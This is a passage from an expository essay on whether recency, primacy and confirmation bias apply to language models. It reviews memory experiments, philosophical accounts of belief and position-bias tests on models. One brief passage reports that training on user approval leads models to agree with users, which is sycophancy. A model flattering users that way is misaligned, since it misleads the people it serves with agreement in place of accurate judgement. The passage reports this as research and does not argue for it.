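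Fading over time is at best one of several causes of recency effects, even in animals. A critic can answer that pigeons still experience the passage of time, and the results with pictures do look like fading, since the last picture loses its advantage with delay. But sounds gave the opposite result. Wright (2007), in *An Experimental Analysis of Memory Processing*, reports that when rhesus monkeys heard lists of four sounds, memory for the first sound weakened with delay and memory for the last grew stronger, which simple fading can't explain. According to a summary by the Wright Lab, further experiments with sounds found that items in a list interfere with memory for one another, both forwards and backwards.

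People with anterograde amnesia are closer to a language model in one respect, because they retain very little of what happens to them from day to day. Talmi, Caplan and colleagues (2015), in *Long-Term Recency in Anterograde Amnesia*, gave nine such patients and 15 healthy people lists of nine words to recall. Sometimes recall followed at once. Sometimes 30 seconds of arithmetic came first, and sometimes the participants also did 15 seconds of arithmetic between one word and the next. Both groups recalled the last few words better than the middle ones when recall was immediate. The arithmetic at the end removed this advantage, but it returned when arithmetic also separated the words. The patients recalled fewer of the separated words than the healthy people did, but the last words had a similar advantage in both groups. (With only nine patients, the experiment could easily have missed a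 moderate difference.)

Simple fading does not easily explain why the advantage returned, because the last word was about 30 seconds old in both conditions with arithmetic. Talmi and colleagues explain it with a ratio rule, in which a word's chance of recall depends on its age relative to the ages of competing words. By their timings, the second-last word was about 8 times as old as the last when recall was immediate, 1.1 times as old with arithmetic only at the end, and 1.6 times as old when arithmetic also separated the words. The rule could work just as well on a text, with distances counted in words instead of seconds.

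The participants also heard a minute of a popular song after each list. At the end, every patient could name at least one of the nine songs, and as a group they showed a recency effect for songs too, though some had said they did not remember hearing any. A person can therefore show the effect without remembering the events that produced it.

A recency effect may need little memory, as an experiment with honeybees suggests. In *Serial Position Learning in Honeybees*, Menzel (2009) trained bees to fly down a tunnel and turn left or right depending on whether a signal in it was blue or yellow. They learned this best when the signal was close to the turn, less well when it was further back, and not at all when it was at the furthest of four positions. Menzel attributes most of the result to simple associations between signals and reward, and notes that a dominant recency effect does not require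 a memory for the whole sequence. The running average didn't store the whole sequence either, only a single number. Because the signal nearest the turn was also the latest, the experiment can't show whether distance or recency produced the effect.

All these subjects met the items one after another. Suppose instead that a reader gets ten witness statements at once, laid out in a row on a table. She looks back and forth among them as she likes, and whichever one is at the right-hand end influences her more than it should. This is a bias, but calling it "recency" would be misleading because no statement reached her later than the others. The critics are right that the word implies an order in which things arrive or are taken in.

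A language model resembles this reader because the computer can process a whole prompt in parallel, but causal masking gives the prompt a direction that the table lacks. This is a reason to call the last page "last" that doesn't apply to the right-hand statement. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by reporting an advantage for the final position.

### Views, motives and membership

The critics' first premise is also too strong for confirmation bias. Nickerson describes an unmotivated form of the bias, which shows that wanting to keep a view is only one of its causes, so the definition requires only having a view.

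Having a view is harder to define. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that on a fine-grained account of belief, such as that of the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, this discomfort is part of what belief is, so a system that never feels it may not believe anything. On a coarser account, discomfort merely accompanies belief in creatures like us. Experiments on models cannot settle this, because the two accounts differ on which results would count as evidence of belief.

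The premise that models lack what a bias presupposes is most plausible for some of the social biases. In-group bias, for example, requires belonging to a group. A model that belongs to no nation can write too kindly about the French, but it is not favouring its own group. Authority bias only requires giving a professor's claim more weight than the professor's reliability warrants, which someone with no social standing can do. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments* (2024) mentions research in which models' responses to other people's opinions reflected both biases. The term "authority bias" can be literally correct here, but "in-group bias" needs an explanation of which group is the model's own, unless the prompt has assigned it one.

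### What models have in place of time

Whether models lack a past depends on whether "past" means felt duration, elapsed time or order. The critics have good evidence on elapsed time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long each of 68 tasks would take them and then timed the work. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for its GPT-4o. GPT-4o's estimates were also wrong when it was asked just after finishing. It gave 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer jobs that had run for ten minutes.

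GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with the true durations. But on 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder was faster, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice, apparently because it was judging by difficulty. A model's context doesn't record the time between tokens, and the prompt doesn't mention the hardware and network delays that affect the model's speed. Developers can add timestamps to the context, and newer models may do better with them, but reading a timestamp is different from noticing that time has passed.

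Models can use the amount of text as a substitute for elapsed time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models 300 pairs of conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate. Given only the text, and told that one model had written both responses at a constant speed, they were right between 66.8 and 91.5 per cent of the time. The experimenters then added token counts and timestamps showing that the longer response had taken less time. The smallest models mostly still chose the longer response, and one agreed with the timestamps in only 12.9 per cent of cases. A model trained to reason at length agreed with them in 99.1 per cent.

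Wang and colleagues conclude that models can perceive the passage of time. Their results support the weaker claim that models can infer durations from the length of a text, as a person might guess from a diary's thickness how many years it covers. *A few thoughts about the temporality of LLMs*, a short essay, describes what looks like this kind of inference in ordinary use. After half an hour of conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 urged the essay's author to do something else. When questioned, it tended to overstate the conversation's duration three- or fourfold, citing the amount of text and the range of topics. This is one user's impression, but it fits the experiments.

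A model's answers are poor evidence of whether it feels time pass. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, turned five known illusions of time into pairs of short stories. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either busy with household tasks or watching a ceiling fan spin, and participants and models had to choose which evening felt longer to her. In stories of this type, people chose the empty evening 70 per cent of the time, and 14 models chose it 84 per cent of the time on average. Across all five illusions, the models reproduced every effect that the 60 human participants showed, and their preference for the predicted answer was 17 percentage points stronger on average.

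Bao and Srikumar write that a model predicts what would feel longer to a person, so nobody need conclude that the model's own time slows down when little happens. They also asked which passage felt longer to read, and the models distinguished this question from the one about Emily more sharply than people did. Good knowledge of how people describe time would produce such answers without any feeling of duration. The critics can therefore cite this as a clear case of a system showing the pattern of a human distortion while quite possibly lacking the distorted experience.

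Every token in a model's context still has a position, which is all a serial-position effect requires. Position is not enough for recency bias in the looser sense of overrating recent events. A model without a remembered past can come closest to that through date preference, which requires only that the text indicate when events happened.

### Expectations and beliefs

In the vaping experiment, P(YES) is the probability of a word, not a degree of belief. After "Once upon a", a model gives a very high probability to "time" without having an opinion on anything. After half a pamphlet arguing that the earth is flat, it may well give a high probability to "flat". A belief is more robust than this. A person who believes that vaping is harmful says yes when asked whether it is harmful and no when asked whether it is safe, relies on the belief when advising a friend, and keeps it when handed a pamphlet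 that argues otherwise.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed similar standards for a model's internal states. To count as belief-like, a state should be accurate, coherent with the model's other belief-like states and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. A single next-token probability cannot show that a model meets these standards, though several probabilities, measured under different wordings and in different tasks, could provide some evidence.

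Daniel Dennett's account of belief requires less. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. If this works reliably, then on Dennett's account the system has those beliefs in the only sense that matters. A drawback, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, may be that chess computers also count as true believers.

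Even on Dennett's account, a model will have beliefs about some subjects and not others. If it answers that vaping is harmful whichever page comes first, then "it believes vaping is harmful" is useful for predicting its answers. If the answer changes with the order, as some answers did in the experiment, the prediction fails. An answer that changes so easily is evidence against the claim that the model was protecting a settled view. But the first page might itself supply the view, and the model might then process the second page in light of it. Primacy would then be a form of confirmation bias, but the order effect alone can't show this.

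Grzankowski and colleagues think that people are entitled to attribute beliefs and knowledge, understood in undemanding terms, to models unless there is a specific reason not to. They urge more caution about consciousness. They reply to the objection that a model only predicts the next token by arguing that the prediction can itself be a reasoning task. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" requires a step of logic or something equivalent. They add that people can use explanations in terms of beliefs to predict what a model will do on new tasks, whereas "it predicts tokens" is consistent with any output.

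Their default is weaker for beliefs that a model professes than for beliefs that show in its work. They accept that training on people's reports of experience plausibly explains a model's own reports, without assuming that the model experiences anything. A critic can say the same about professed convictions, since the training text is full of people declaring and defending their beliefs. How a model uses evidence is a better guide to what it believes than what it says about its opinions.

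A model can also weigh evidence in the way characteristic of confirmation bias without wanting anything. Suppose a piece of evidence should multiply the odds on a hypothesis by 3 if it is favourable and divide them by 3 if it is contrary. A judge who starts at 9 to 1 should then move to 27 to 1 or to 3 to 1. If contrary evidence moves him only to 6 to 1, he has given it too little weight. If he also gives favourable evidence too little weight when he starts at 1 to 9, the same evidence counts for more or less depending on the view he already holds, which the norm forbids. A program could make these errors without caring about the hypothesis. Critics can reply that the program's starting odds are not a view it holds, but their case would then rest only on its lack of beliefs, and no longer on its lack of a wish to keep them.

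### Reasoning with other people

Confirmation bias might depend on social life. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. Someone trying to convince others has little use for opposing arguments, which their opponents will supply anyway. On this theory, producing one-sided arguments is not a malfunction, and it leads to bad results mainly when people reason alone or with others who already agree.

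If the theory is right, people have confirmation bias because they argue with each other, and a system that never argued with anyone would lack the original reason for it. Such a system could still have the bias, because the theory only explains how the bias originated in people. A hermit who defends his theory of the tides still has confirmation bias even if he argues with nobody, unless the bias is defined to include its social history.

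Training on human text could also substitute for that history. In much of this text, including essays, speeches, reviews and legal briefs, people argue one side of a case to an audience. A system that learns to continue such texts will learn to keep arguing the side they began with. The model could acquire this one-sidedness without the purpose it served for the writers.

Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's training is the wrong kind of history for understanding language, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues classify this as an argument by exclusion, one that takes the wrong history to rule out a mental capacity altogether. Bender's argument predates ChatGPT and similar chatbots, whose training includes a step with listeners of a sort. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the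 model towards the answers those people prefer. The effect of the answers on an audience therefore helps to determine which of the model's habits survive, much as Mercier and Sperber suppose that success in argument did among our ancestors.

However, the two kinds of selection favour different habits. An arguer gains by persuading the listener, whereas a model trained on approval can often get it by agreeing with the listener, which leads to sycophancy. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for biases in models, accordingly puts the biases it attributes to such training in a separate family. Training on approval is a plausible substitute for social life, but it is therefore more likely to produce deference to the user's view than stubbornness about the model's own. If a model is stubborn, the cause is probably something other than this training.

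### Whether a regularity is enough

Many of the researchers who run the tests would reject the critics' first premise. Huang and colleagues define cognitive bias in a language model as "systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers" on tasks where the correct answer can be computed. This definition doesn't require a past, a belief or other people. It is practical because anyone can check whether a model meets it, and because a distorted risk assessment harms a patient just as much if the model that produced it has no mind. Grzankowski and colleagues, who do not want to assume that a model's processes are cognitive, are also willing to replace "cognitive bias" with a term for systematic deviations from the best performance.

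Critics can reply that this wording makes the term too broad, since it would also give a cognitive bias to a kitchen scale that always reads five grams too heavy. The same objection could be raised against some of the results in *CogBias*. Three models chose the first-listed answer to opinion questions 77 to 79 per cent of the time, when chance would give 36.8 per cent. A program that always printed the first option would score 100 per cent, but we would learn nothing about cognition from its score.

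This reply works against the definition, but it doesn't restore the critics' own definition. We can't infer from the kitchen scale's error how it would handle other evidence or another kind of question, because it has no other behaviour. The functional reading does make predictions about other tasks, so it isn't trivial, and a few new results could refute it. Huang and colleagues themselves look beyond regularities in behaviour for stable features inside the models because, as they write, behaviour alone cannot distinguish such features from sensitivity to the surface of a prompt.

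Nearly everything a model writes depends on its training text, so the label "language bias" fits every error equally well and does not predict which errors will occur. In particular, it gives no reason to expect a model to favour the first of two pages over the second.

### What the argument defeats

The argument does not refute the behavioural reading, which concerns only outputs that the critics already accept. It does not refute the functional reading of recency bias either, because a disposition to overweight the last item requires only that the items have an order. The functional reading of confirmation bias requires something that plays the part of a prior view, and experiments can look for that. The argument does succeed against the functional reading of biases such as in-group favouritism, because a system that belongs to no group has nothing to play the part of an in-group.

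The argument is a useful but incomplete objection to the mechanistic reading. It succeeds if the human effect depends on rehearsal or on a felt ease of recall, but critics would have to show that it does. Monkeys remembered some sounds better after a delay, which is a reason not to guess the mechanism in humans or animals from the name of the bias.

The argument most weakens the mentalistic reading. A model that cannot tell eight seconds from forty-two is unlikely to have a bias that consists in how its own past feels to it. It is less clear whether models lack beliefs and motives. On an account that requires discomfort at contrary evidence, the mentalistic reading of confirmation bias is probably false of current models, but on Dennett's account it could be true of any model whose treatment of evidence is best predicted by supposing that it has made up its mind.

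## Recency: order effects and how they are tested

Suppose a language model reads ten dated inspection reports on a restaurant and then answers questions about them. At least four results could be called recency bias. The model might reproduce the last report in the prompt more accurately than the ones in the middle. It might give that report the most weight when estimating the risk of food poisoning, even if all ten deserve equal weight. It might tend to choose the last option when given a list of four ratings. Or it might follow the report with the latest date, wherever it appears in the prompt.

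Not all of these would be errors. Poor recall of the middle reports is a limit of memory, like the dip in the middle of Murdock's curve. Following the latest report may be reasonable, because a kitchen can change in a year. A preference for the last rating is harder to defend, since the order of the ratings carries no information about the kitchen.

A system can have any one of these tendencies without the others, so a test of one is not evidence about the rest. A program can always pick the last rating without processing the reports. The running average gives late inputs more weight but can't reproduce any of them. A program that sorts the reports by date and uses only the newest has a strong date preference, but shuffling the prompt doesn't change its answers.

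### How people weigh evidence in sequence

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, an influential theory of how people weigh successive pieces of evidence. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues summarise it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people who give an estimate after each item start from their current belief and adjust it according to how strongly the item supports or contradicts it. A contrary item lowers their confidence more when that confidence is high. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, add that a favourable item raises a high belief less than a low one.

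In a simplified version, the belief B is a number from 0 to 1, and each item has a strength s, also from 0 to 1:

after a favourable item: new B = B + (1 − B) × s

after a contrary item: new B = B − B × s

Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees one favourable and one contrary item, each with a strength of 0.5. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the contrary item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both orders, the final belief is on the side that the last item supports.

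Under Bayes' rule, however, both orders end at 0.5. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies the odds by 3, and an equally strong contrary item should divide them by 3, so the order doesn't matter. Someone who follows the adjustment rule takes the same first step as a Bayesian but overshoots on the second.

Under the simplified rule, if the favourable item has strength s and the contrary one strength t, the two orders lead to final beliefs that differ by s × t, whatever the starting belief. Stronger conflicting items should therefore produce more recency. Two favourable items should produce no order effect; with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, they raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.8 in either order.

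*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support the theory. People showed recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and showed more of it when the items were further apart in value. The effect remained after training meant to help them understand the task.

People sometimes give more weight to early evidence, an effect called primacy. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people formed an impression of a person from a list of descriptive words. The early words had more influence, whether the list ran from favourable to unfavourable or the other way. In their theory, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people receive a short series of simple items and give only one judgement, at the end.

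In most tests of language models, the prompt contains all the evidence and the model answers once, which is closer to Asch's procedure than to a series of estimates. The primacy that Han and colleagues found with the vaping pages may therefore be similar to what people would show. To test for the recency that people show when they answer step by step, an experimenter would have to present each page in a separate turn and ask for a new estimate after each one.

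### Evidence order in language models

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a tool or a user proposes an answer to a model that already favours some answers over others. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15, for example, is 127, but a calculator reports 137. They describe the model's final preference between two answers, measured in log odds, as

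final log odds = w × initial log odds + effect of the message

A Bayesian reasoner has w = 1, so the message adds to the initial preference without weakening it. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their initial preference.

The same rule produces recency if it applies to each of two messages in turn. Suppose w is 0.4 and a model starts with no preference between A and B. The first message moves it 2 nats towards A, and the second, equally strong, favours B. The final log odds are 0.4 × 2 − 2 = −1.2, or about 3.3 to 1 in favour of B. If the messages come in the opposite order, the odds are about 3.3 to 1 in favour of A, whereas a Bayesian would end with even odds both times. Kawada and Kellis report that successive messages produced the order effects their theory predicts. They also found that w was higher for a sentence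 from the user than for a tool's output with the same value, so recency should be weaker when the evidence comes from the user.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the opposite effect. The experimenters put the same item of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, filled the other places with neutral text in a fixed order, and recorded the probability that each model stated. In four of the systems, including Qwen3 with and without thinking mode, the item changed this probability more when it came first.

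Neither of the rules above predicts this result. Under Hogarth and Einhorn's rule, neutral items don't change a belief, so the position of the one informative item should not matter. Under Kawada and Kellis's rule, neutral text might weaken the effect of what came before it, but that would favour late evidence.

Order can matter even in purely numerical tasks. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) describes tests in which a language model had to predict an unknown function from a few observations. Its final predictions could differ when the same observations arrived in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for such tasks, reached the same final state in every order, so the order dependence came from the language model and not from the data.

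These results count against the general claim that language models give late evidence too much weight. The claim fits the arithmetic tests but not the tests with neutral text or the vaping pages. On the functional reading, a bias has to hold across tasks, and here even the direction of the effect changes between tasks. It could still be true that models give too much weight to later answers when tools propose several in succession.

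### Changing the order and nothing else

In a permutation test, an experimenter gives the model the same material in different orders and compares the answers. Han and colleagues needed only two orders because each question had two pages. Three documents have six possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800, so with longer lists experimenters usually move one item through the list and keep the others in the same order.

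In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write neutral overviews of 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with each set presented in all six orders. One article in each set supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one was neutral. For all three stances, the overviews scored as closer in meaning to an article when it came first than when it came second or third. Second and third place did not differ, so there was a primacy effect but no recency effect.

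Every article appeared equally often in every position, so an article's style or opinions cannot explain the result. But position accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in similarity, and it had no significant effect on measures of shared wording and factual consistency.

As in the vaping experiment, changed answers are evidence of a position bias only if they mostly favour the same position. Some may also change by chance, so when a model samples tokens at random, the experimenter should run the same order twice to see how many answers change anyway.

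### Documents and answer options

Nelson Liu and colleagues reported the best-known position effect in language models in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They varied the position of the document that contained the answer to a question within a list of other documents. Accuracy was highest when that document was near the beginning or the end, as in Murdock's curve. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) by Li, Li and colleagues.

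Li and colleagues repeated the test with eight newer models, placing the important document at five positions among 20. They measured the spread, a model's accuracy at its best position minus its accuracy at its worst. Most models still did better at the ends than in the middle, but the differences were much smaller. In English, the spread was 6.8 points for the smallest model and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the others.

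Even those small spreads may partly be chance. The spread is the difference between the best and worst of five scores, so it will nearly always be above zero, even if position has no effect. Each score came from 500 questions, so if a model answers about 70 per cent of them correctly, the standard error of one score is about 2 points. Using the same questions at every position makes the comparison more precise than this, but a spread of 2 or 3 points is still weak evidence of a position effect.

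Li and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects. They put the correct option at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D. This reveals a preference for A that would be hidden in an ordinary exam, where the correct answers are distributed evenly among the letters. The table shows some of the spreads they found, in percentage points, with thinking mode off. The number after "Qwen3" is the model's size in billions of parameters. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

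| Model | English options, direct answer | English options, step by step | Chinese options, step by step | Arabic options, step by step | English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
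| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

The smallest model had by far the most position bias in English. When the prompt included five solved examples and asked for a direct answer, its accuracy fell by 56.9 points as the correct option moved from A to B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is weak once the smallest model is excluded. Averaged over four kinds of prompt in English, the spread was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 4.4 for GPT-5.2 and 6.6 for Qwen3-235B.

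Language mattered at least as much. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.2's spread was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Its average over Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish was 9.2 points, the same as the far smaller Qwen3-8B's. The tests in these languages used only 1,425 questions each, so they were less precise than the English one, but chance would not produce a 20-point difference.

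Li and colleagues also describe models in thinking mode as "nearly immune to position bias". They tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and both models' accuracy varied less across positions with thinking mode on. DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve on the English options, because its accuracy already varied by only 1.5 points across positions when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5.2's result in Chinese does not refute the claim, since thinking mode was off, but it does show that neither a large model nor a request to reason step by step is enough to prevent position bias. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 with thinking mode on.

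The tests with neutral text are more direct evidence against general immunity, because Qwen3 showed primacy in them even in thinking mode. Results may differ between tasks because a model can work out the correct answer to an exam question whatever the order of the options, but has no similar way to check how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

Position also affected options and documents differently. Most models did well when the important document came last, but they generally did best when the correct option came first, and putting it last gave no similar advantage. The same models can therefore find late information well without favouring the last option.

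The multiple-choice test didn't separate an option's position from its letter, because A always came first and D always last. A model biased toward the letter A would get the same score as one biased toward the first position. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) removed the letters from questions given to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a standard measure of how unevenly its choices were spread fell by about half. Letters may explain part of what looks like a preference for a position.

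Jeong and colleagues estimate a model's preference for each position by asking it thousands of times to choose among meaningless strings of letters. They then put correct answers most often in the positions the model chooses least. Suppose a model picks four positions with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct answer then appears in those positions with probabilities of 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48. A model that guessed only by position would be right 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if the answers were spread evenly. The method therefore penalises position preferences rather than just cancelling them out. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67 to 53.3 per cent when the correct answers appeared only in positions it disfavoured.

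Models differ in which end of a list they prefer. Ma cites a 2023 study by Koo and colleagues in which language models judging other models' answers systematically favoured the first or the last one, even when a different answer was best. By contrast, all three models in the opinion test by Huang and colleagues favoured the first option. A claim about which end a particular model favours on a particular task is therefore safer than a claim that language models in general are biased towards the first or last option.

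### Separating words, labels and positions

Swapping the order of two documents is not enough to explain a model's choice when the documents also differ in other ways. Suppose one document recommends Agile and the other, labelled as recent, recommends Waterfall. If the model answers "Waterfall", it may be following the label or the document's position, or it may give that word a higher probability regardless of the documents.

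In a study of Gemma 4, Fitch separated these influences by counterbalancing, or running every combination of order and label. For each pair of words, Fitch measured e, the model's preference in nats for Waterfall over Agile, in four versions of the prompt. The last column gives invented values for a model with a word preference of 0.5 for Waterfall, a label effect of 0.8 towards the recent document, and a position effect of −0.3, where the minus sign means the first document has the advantage.

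| Version | First document | Second document | Invented value of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | older, recommends Agile | recent, recommends Waterfall | 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.0 |
| e₂ | recent, recommends Waterfall | older, recommends Agile | 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6 |
| e₃ | older, recommends Waterfall | recent, recommends Agile | 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.0 |
| e₄ | recent, recommends Agile | older, recommends Waterfall | 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.6 |

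An experimenter who knew only the four results could recover all three effects:

word = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4 = (1.0 + 1.6 + 0.0 − 0.6) / 4 = 0.5

label = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4 = (1.0 + 1.6 − 0.0 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.8

position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4 = (1.0 − 1.6 − 0.0 − 0.6) / 4 = −0.3

The formulas work because each effect has its own pattern of signs, so the others cancel when the experimenter calculates one. Waterfall has the recent label in e₁ and e₂ but not in e₃ and e₄. It comes last in e₁ and e₄ and first in e₂ and e₃. The remaining combination, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4, should be zero, as it is here. A large value would suggest that something else had affected the results.

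Simpler designs misestimate the label effect. An experimenter who only swapped the documents would have e₁ and e₂. Averaging them removes the effect of position but not the preference for the word Waterfall, so the result, 1.3, overstates the label effect by 0.5. If the recent document always came last, as in a chronological list, the experimenter would have e₁ and e₃. Half their difference is 0.5, which understates the label effect because the advantage of first place offsets part of it. In Fitch's pilot tests, which lacked counterbalancing, word preferences produced an apparent swing of 1.58 nats.

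Fitch found a primacy effect in all ten counterbalanced versions, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. Because these figures are half the difference between the two positions, moving a word's document from second to first place multiplied the word's odds by between 1.4 and 5.9. The effect was largest when the documents had neutral headings and identical wording apart from the recommended word, and smallest when the headings were informative and the wording differed.

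Part of this variation may come from the design. When the wordings differed, Fitch averaged over both ways of assigning them to the documents, which could have reduced the measured effect. Tests with identical wordings needed no such averaging. Even so, no single figure from these tests could serve as a measure of Gemma 4's primacy bias.

Labels had a larger effect than position when the two competed directly. In the clearest version of the test, one document presented its recommendation as the official guideline and the other as a new update, effective now. The label effect was 1.05 nats and the position effect was 0.27 nats, a ratio of about four to one. In another version, both documents used a repeated phrase such as "is Agile", and the ratio was only about 2.5 to one.

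The label effect is positive, which by Fitch's formula means that the model favoured the update over the guideline. Gemma 4 thus favoured both the newer document and the document presented first in the same test. If favouring the newer document counts as a recency bias, the model also showed the opposite bias by favouring the one presented first.

The preference for the update may not be a mistake, since a team that has just changed its method usually wants people to follow the new one. The figure of 1.05 also does not isolate the effect of a date. The test compared the update with an official source, so the effect of recency could be larger than the measured difference. The heading and the sentence below it also changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

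The study covers one small model, short prompts and 13 word pairs, all from project management. Even in the clearest test, three of the 13 pairs showed a slight recency effect. The design is more useful than the results because experimenters can apply it to other models and longer texts.

### Invented publication dates

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether language models prefer recent passages when they reorder search results by relevance. They used seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, and 129 search queries. For each query, a model first reordered 100 passages found by a conventional search program. They then added invented publication dates to the passages and had the model reorder its list again. The passage in last place was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was a year older, so the one in first place dated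 from 1926.

Every model's top ten became newer on average, by amounts ranging from 0.8 years for Qwen2.5-72B on one set of queries to 4.8 years for Llama 3 8B on the other. These shifts are small compared with the 90 years that would have resulted if the models had sorted the passages entirely by date.

It is also unclear how much of the shift the dates caused. Because the oldest dates were at the top, almost any reordering, even a random one, would make the top of the list newer and the bottom older. Fang and colleagues found this pattern and took it as evidence of recency bias. They point out that passages ranked 11 to 20 also became newer on average, although nothing in the design forced them to. But random changes would probably make that part of the list newer too, though by less. A second reordering without dates would have shown how much the lists change anyway.

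Their other test has a similar weakness. The experimenters asked four of the models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. Llama 3 8B reversed 25.2 per cent of its choices and Qwen2.5-72B 8.9 per cent. Because the passages were equally relevant, many of the original choices may have been close, so adding almost any text could reverse some of them. Smaller models probably also change their answers more often for reasons unrelated to dates.

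If a preference for newer dates explains the reversals, it is not always an error. A newer passage may be more useful for finding the current visa rules, though not for finding the year of a battle. Readers also have good reason to distrust a passage that mentions websites but is dated 1931.

Counterbalancing the dates could separate a preference for newer passages from instability in the model's choices. The passage the model first chose would receive the newer date in half the trials and the older date in the other half. If Llama 3 8B reversed 25 per cent of its choices when the chosen passage had the older date and 5 per cent when it had the newer one, the dates would clearly matter. If it reversed 20 per cent even when the chosen passage had the newer date, the dates would explain only a small part of the original result.

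## Confirmation bias in seeking evidence

In the tests of order and dates, the experimenters chose everything the models read. Confirmation bias can also affect which evidence people look for, and an experiment can detect this only if the subject chooses the evidence.

### Wason's rule-discovery task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them that these fit a simple rule relating the three numbers. To discover the rule, the students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for choosing each one, and Wason told them whether each triple fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

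The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers rising by two. A student with this idea who tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5 hears "yes" each time and becomes more confident in a wrong rule. She would learn more from trying 1-2-3, because it breaks her rule and still gets a "yes", which shows that her rule is wrong.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, while 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. To measure how far they had looked beyond their own ideas, Wason compared each written reason with the triple it accompanied and with all later triples, then divided the number of incompatible pairs by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22, of whom 15 had no incompatible triples. The 22 had also tested fewer triples, averaging 3.7 against 8.0 for the six. At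 the second announcement, the ratio was 0.50 for students who were now right and 0.19 for those who were wrong again, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Some students also kept a rule after Wason rejected it. In more than half the cases, the next triple they tried still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in other words. This looks more like protecting a view than their earlier choice of triples does, since a student who tries 8-10-12 may only be checking the obvious case first.

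### When positive tests are a mistake

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that the students' strategy failed because of the rule Wason had chosen. They called testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts "yes" a positive test strategy. If the guess is "rising by two" and the rule is "any increasing numbers", every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so positive tests can never refute the guess.

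Now suppose the rule is "even numbers rising by two". The triple 1-3-5 fits the guess, but the experimenter answers "no", which refutes it. Negative tests are useless here, because any triple that breaks the guess also breaks the rule. If the rule is "three even numbers", both kinds of test can refute the guess. The triple 1-3-5 fits the guess but gets a "no", and 4-6-2 breaks the guess but gets a "yes".

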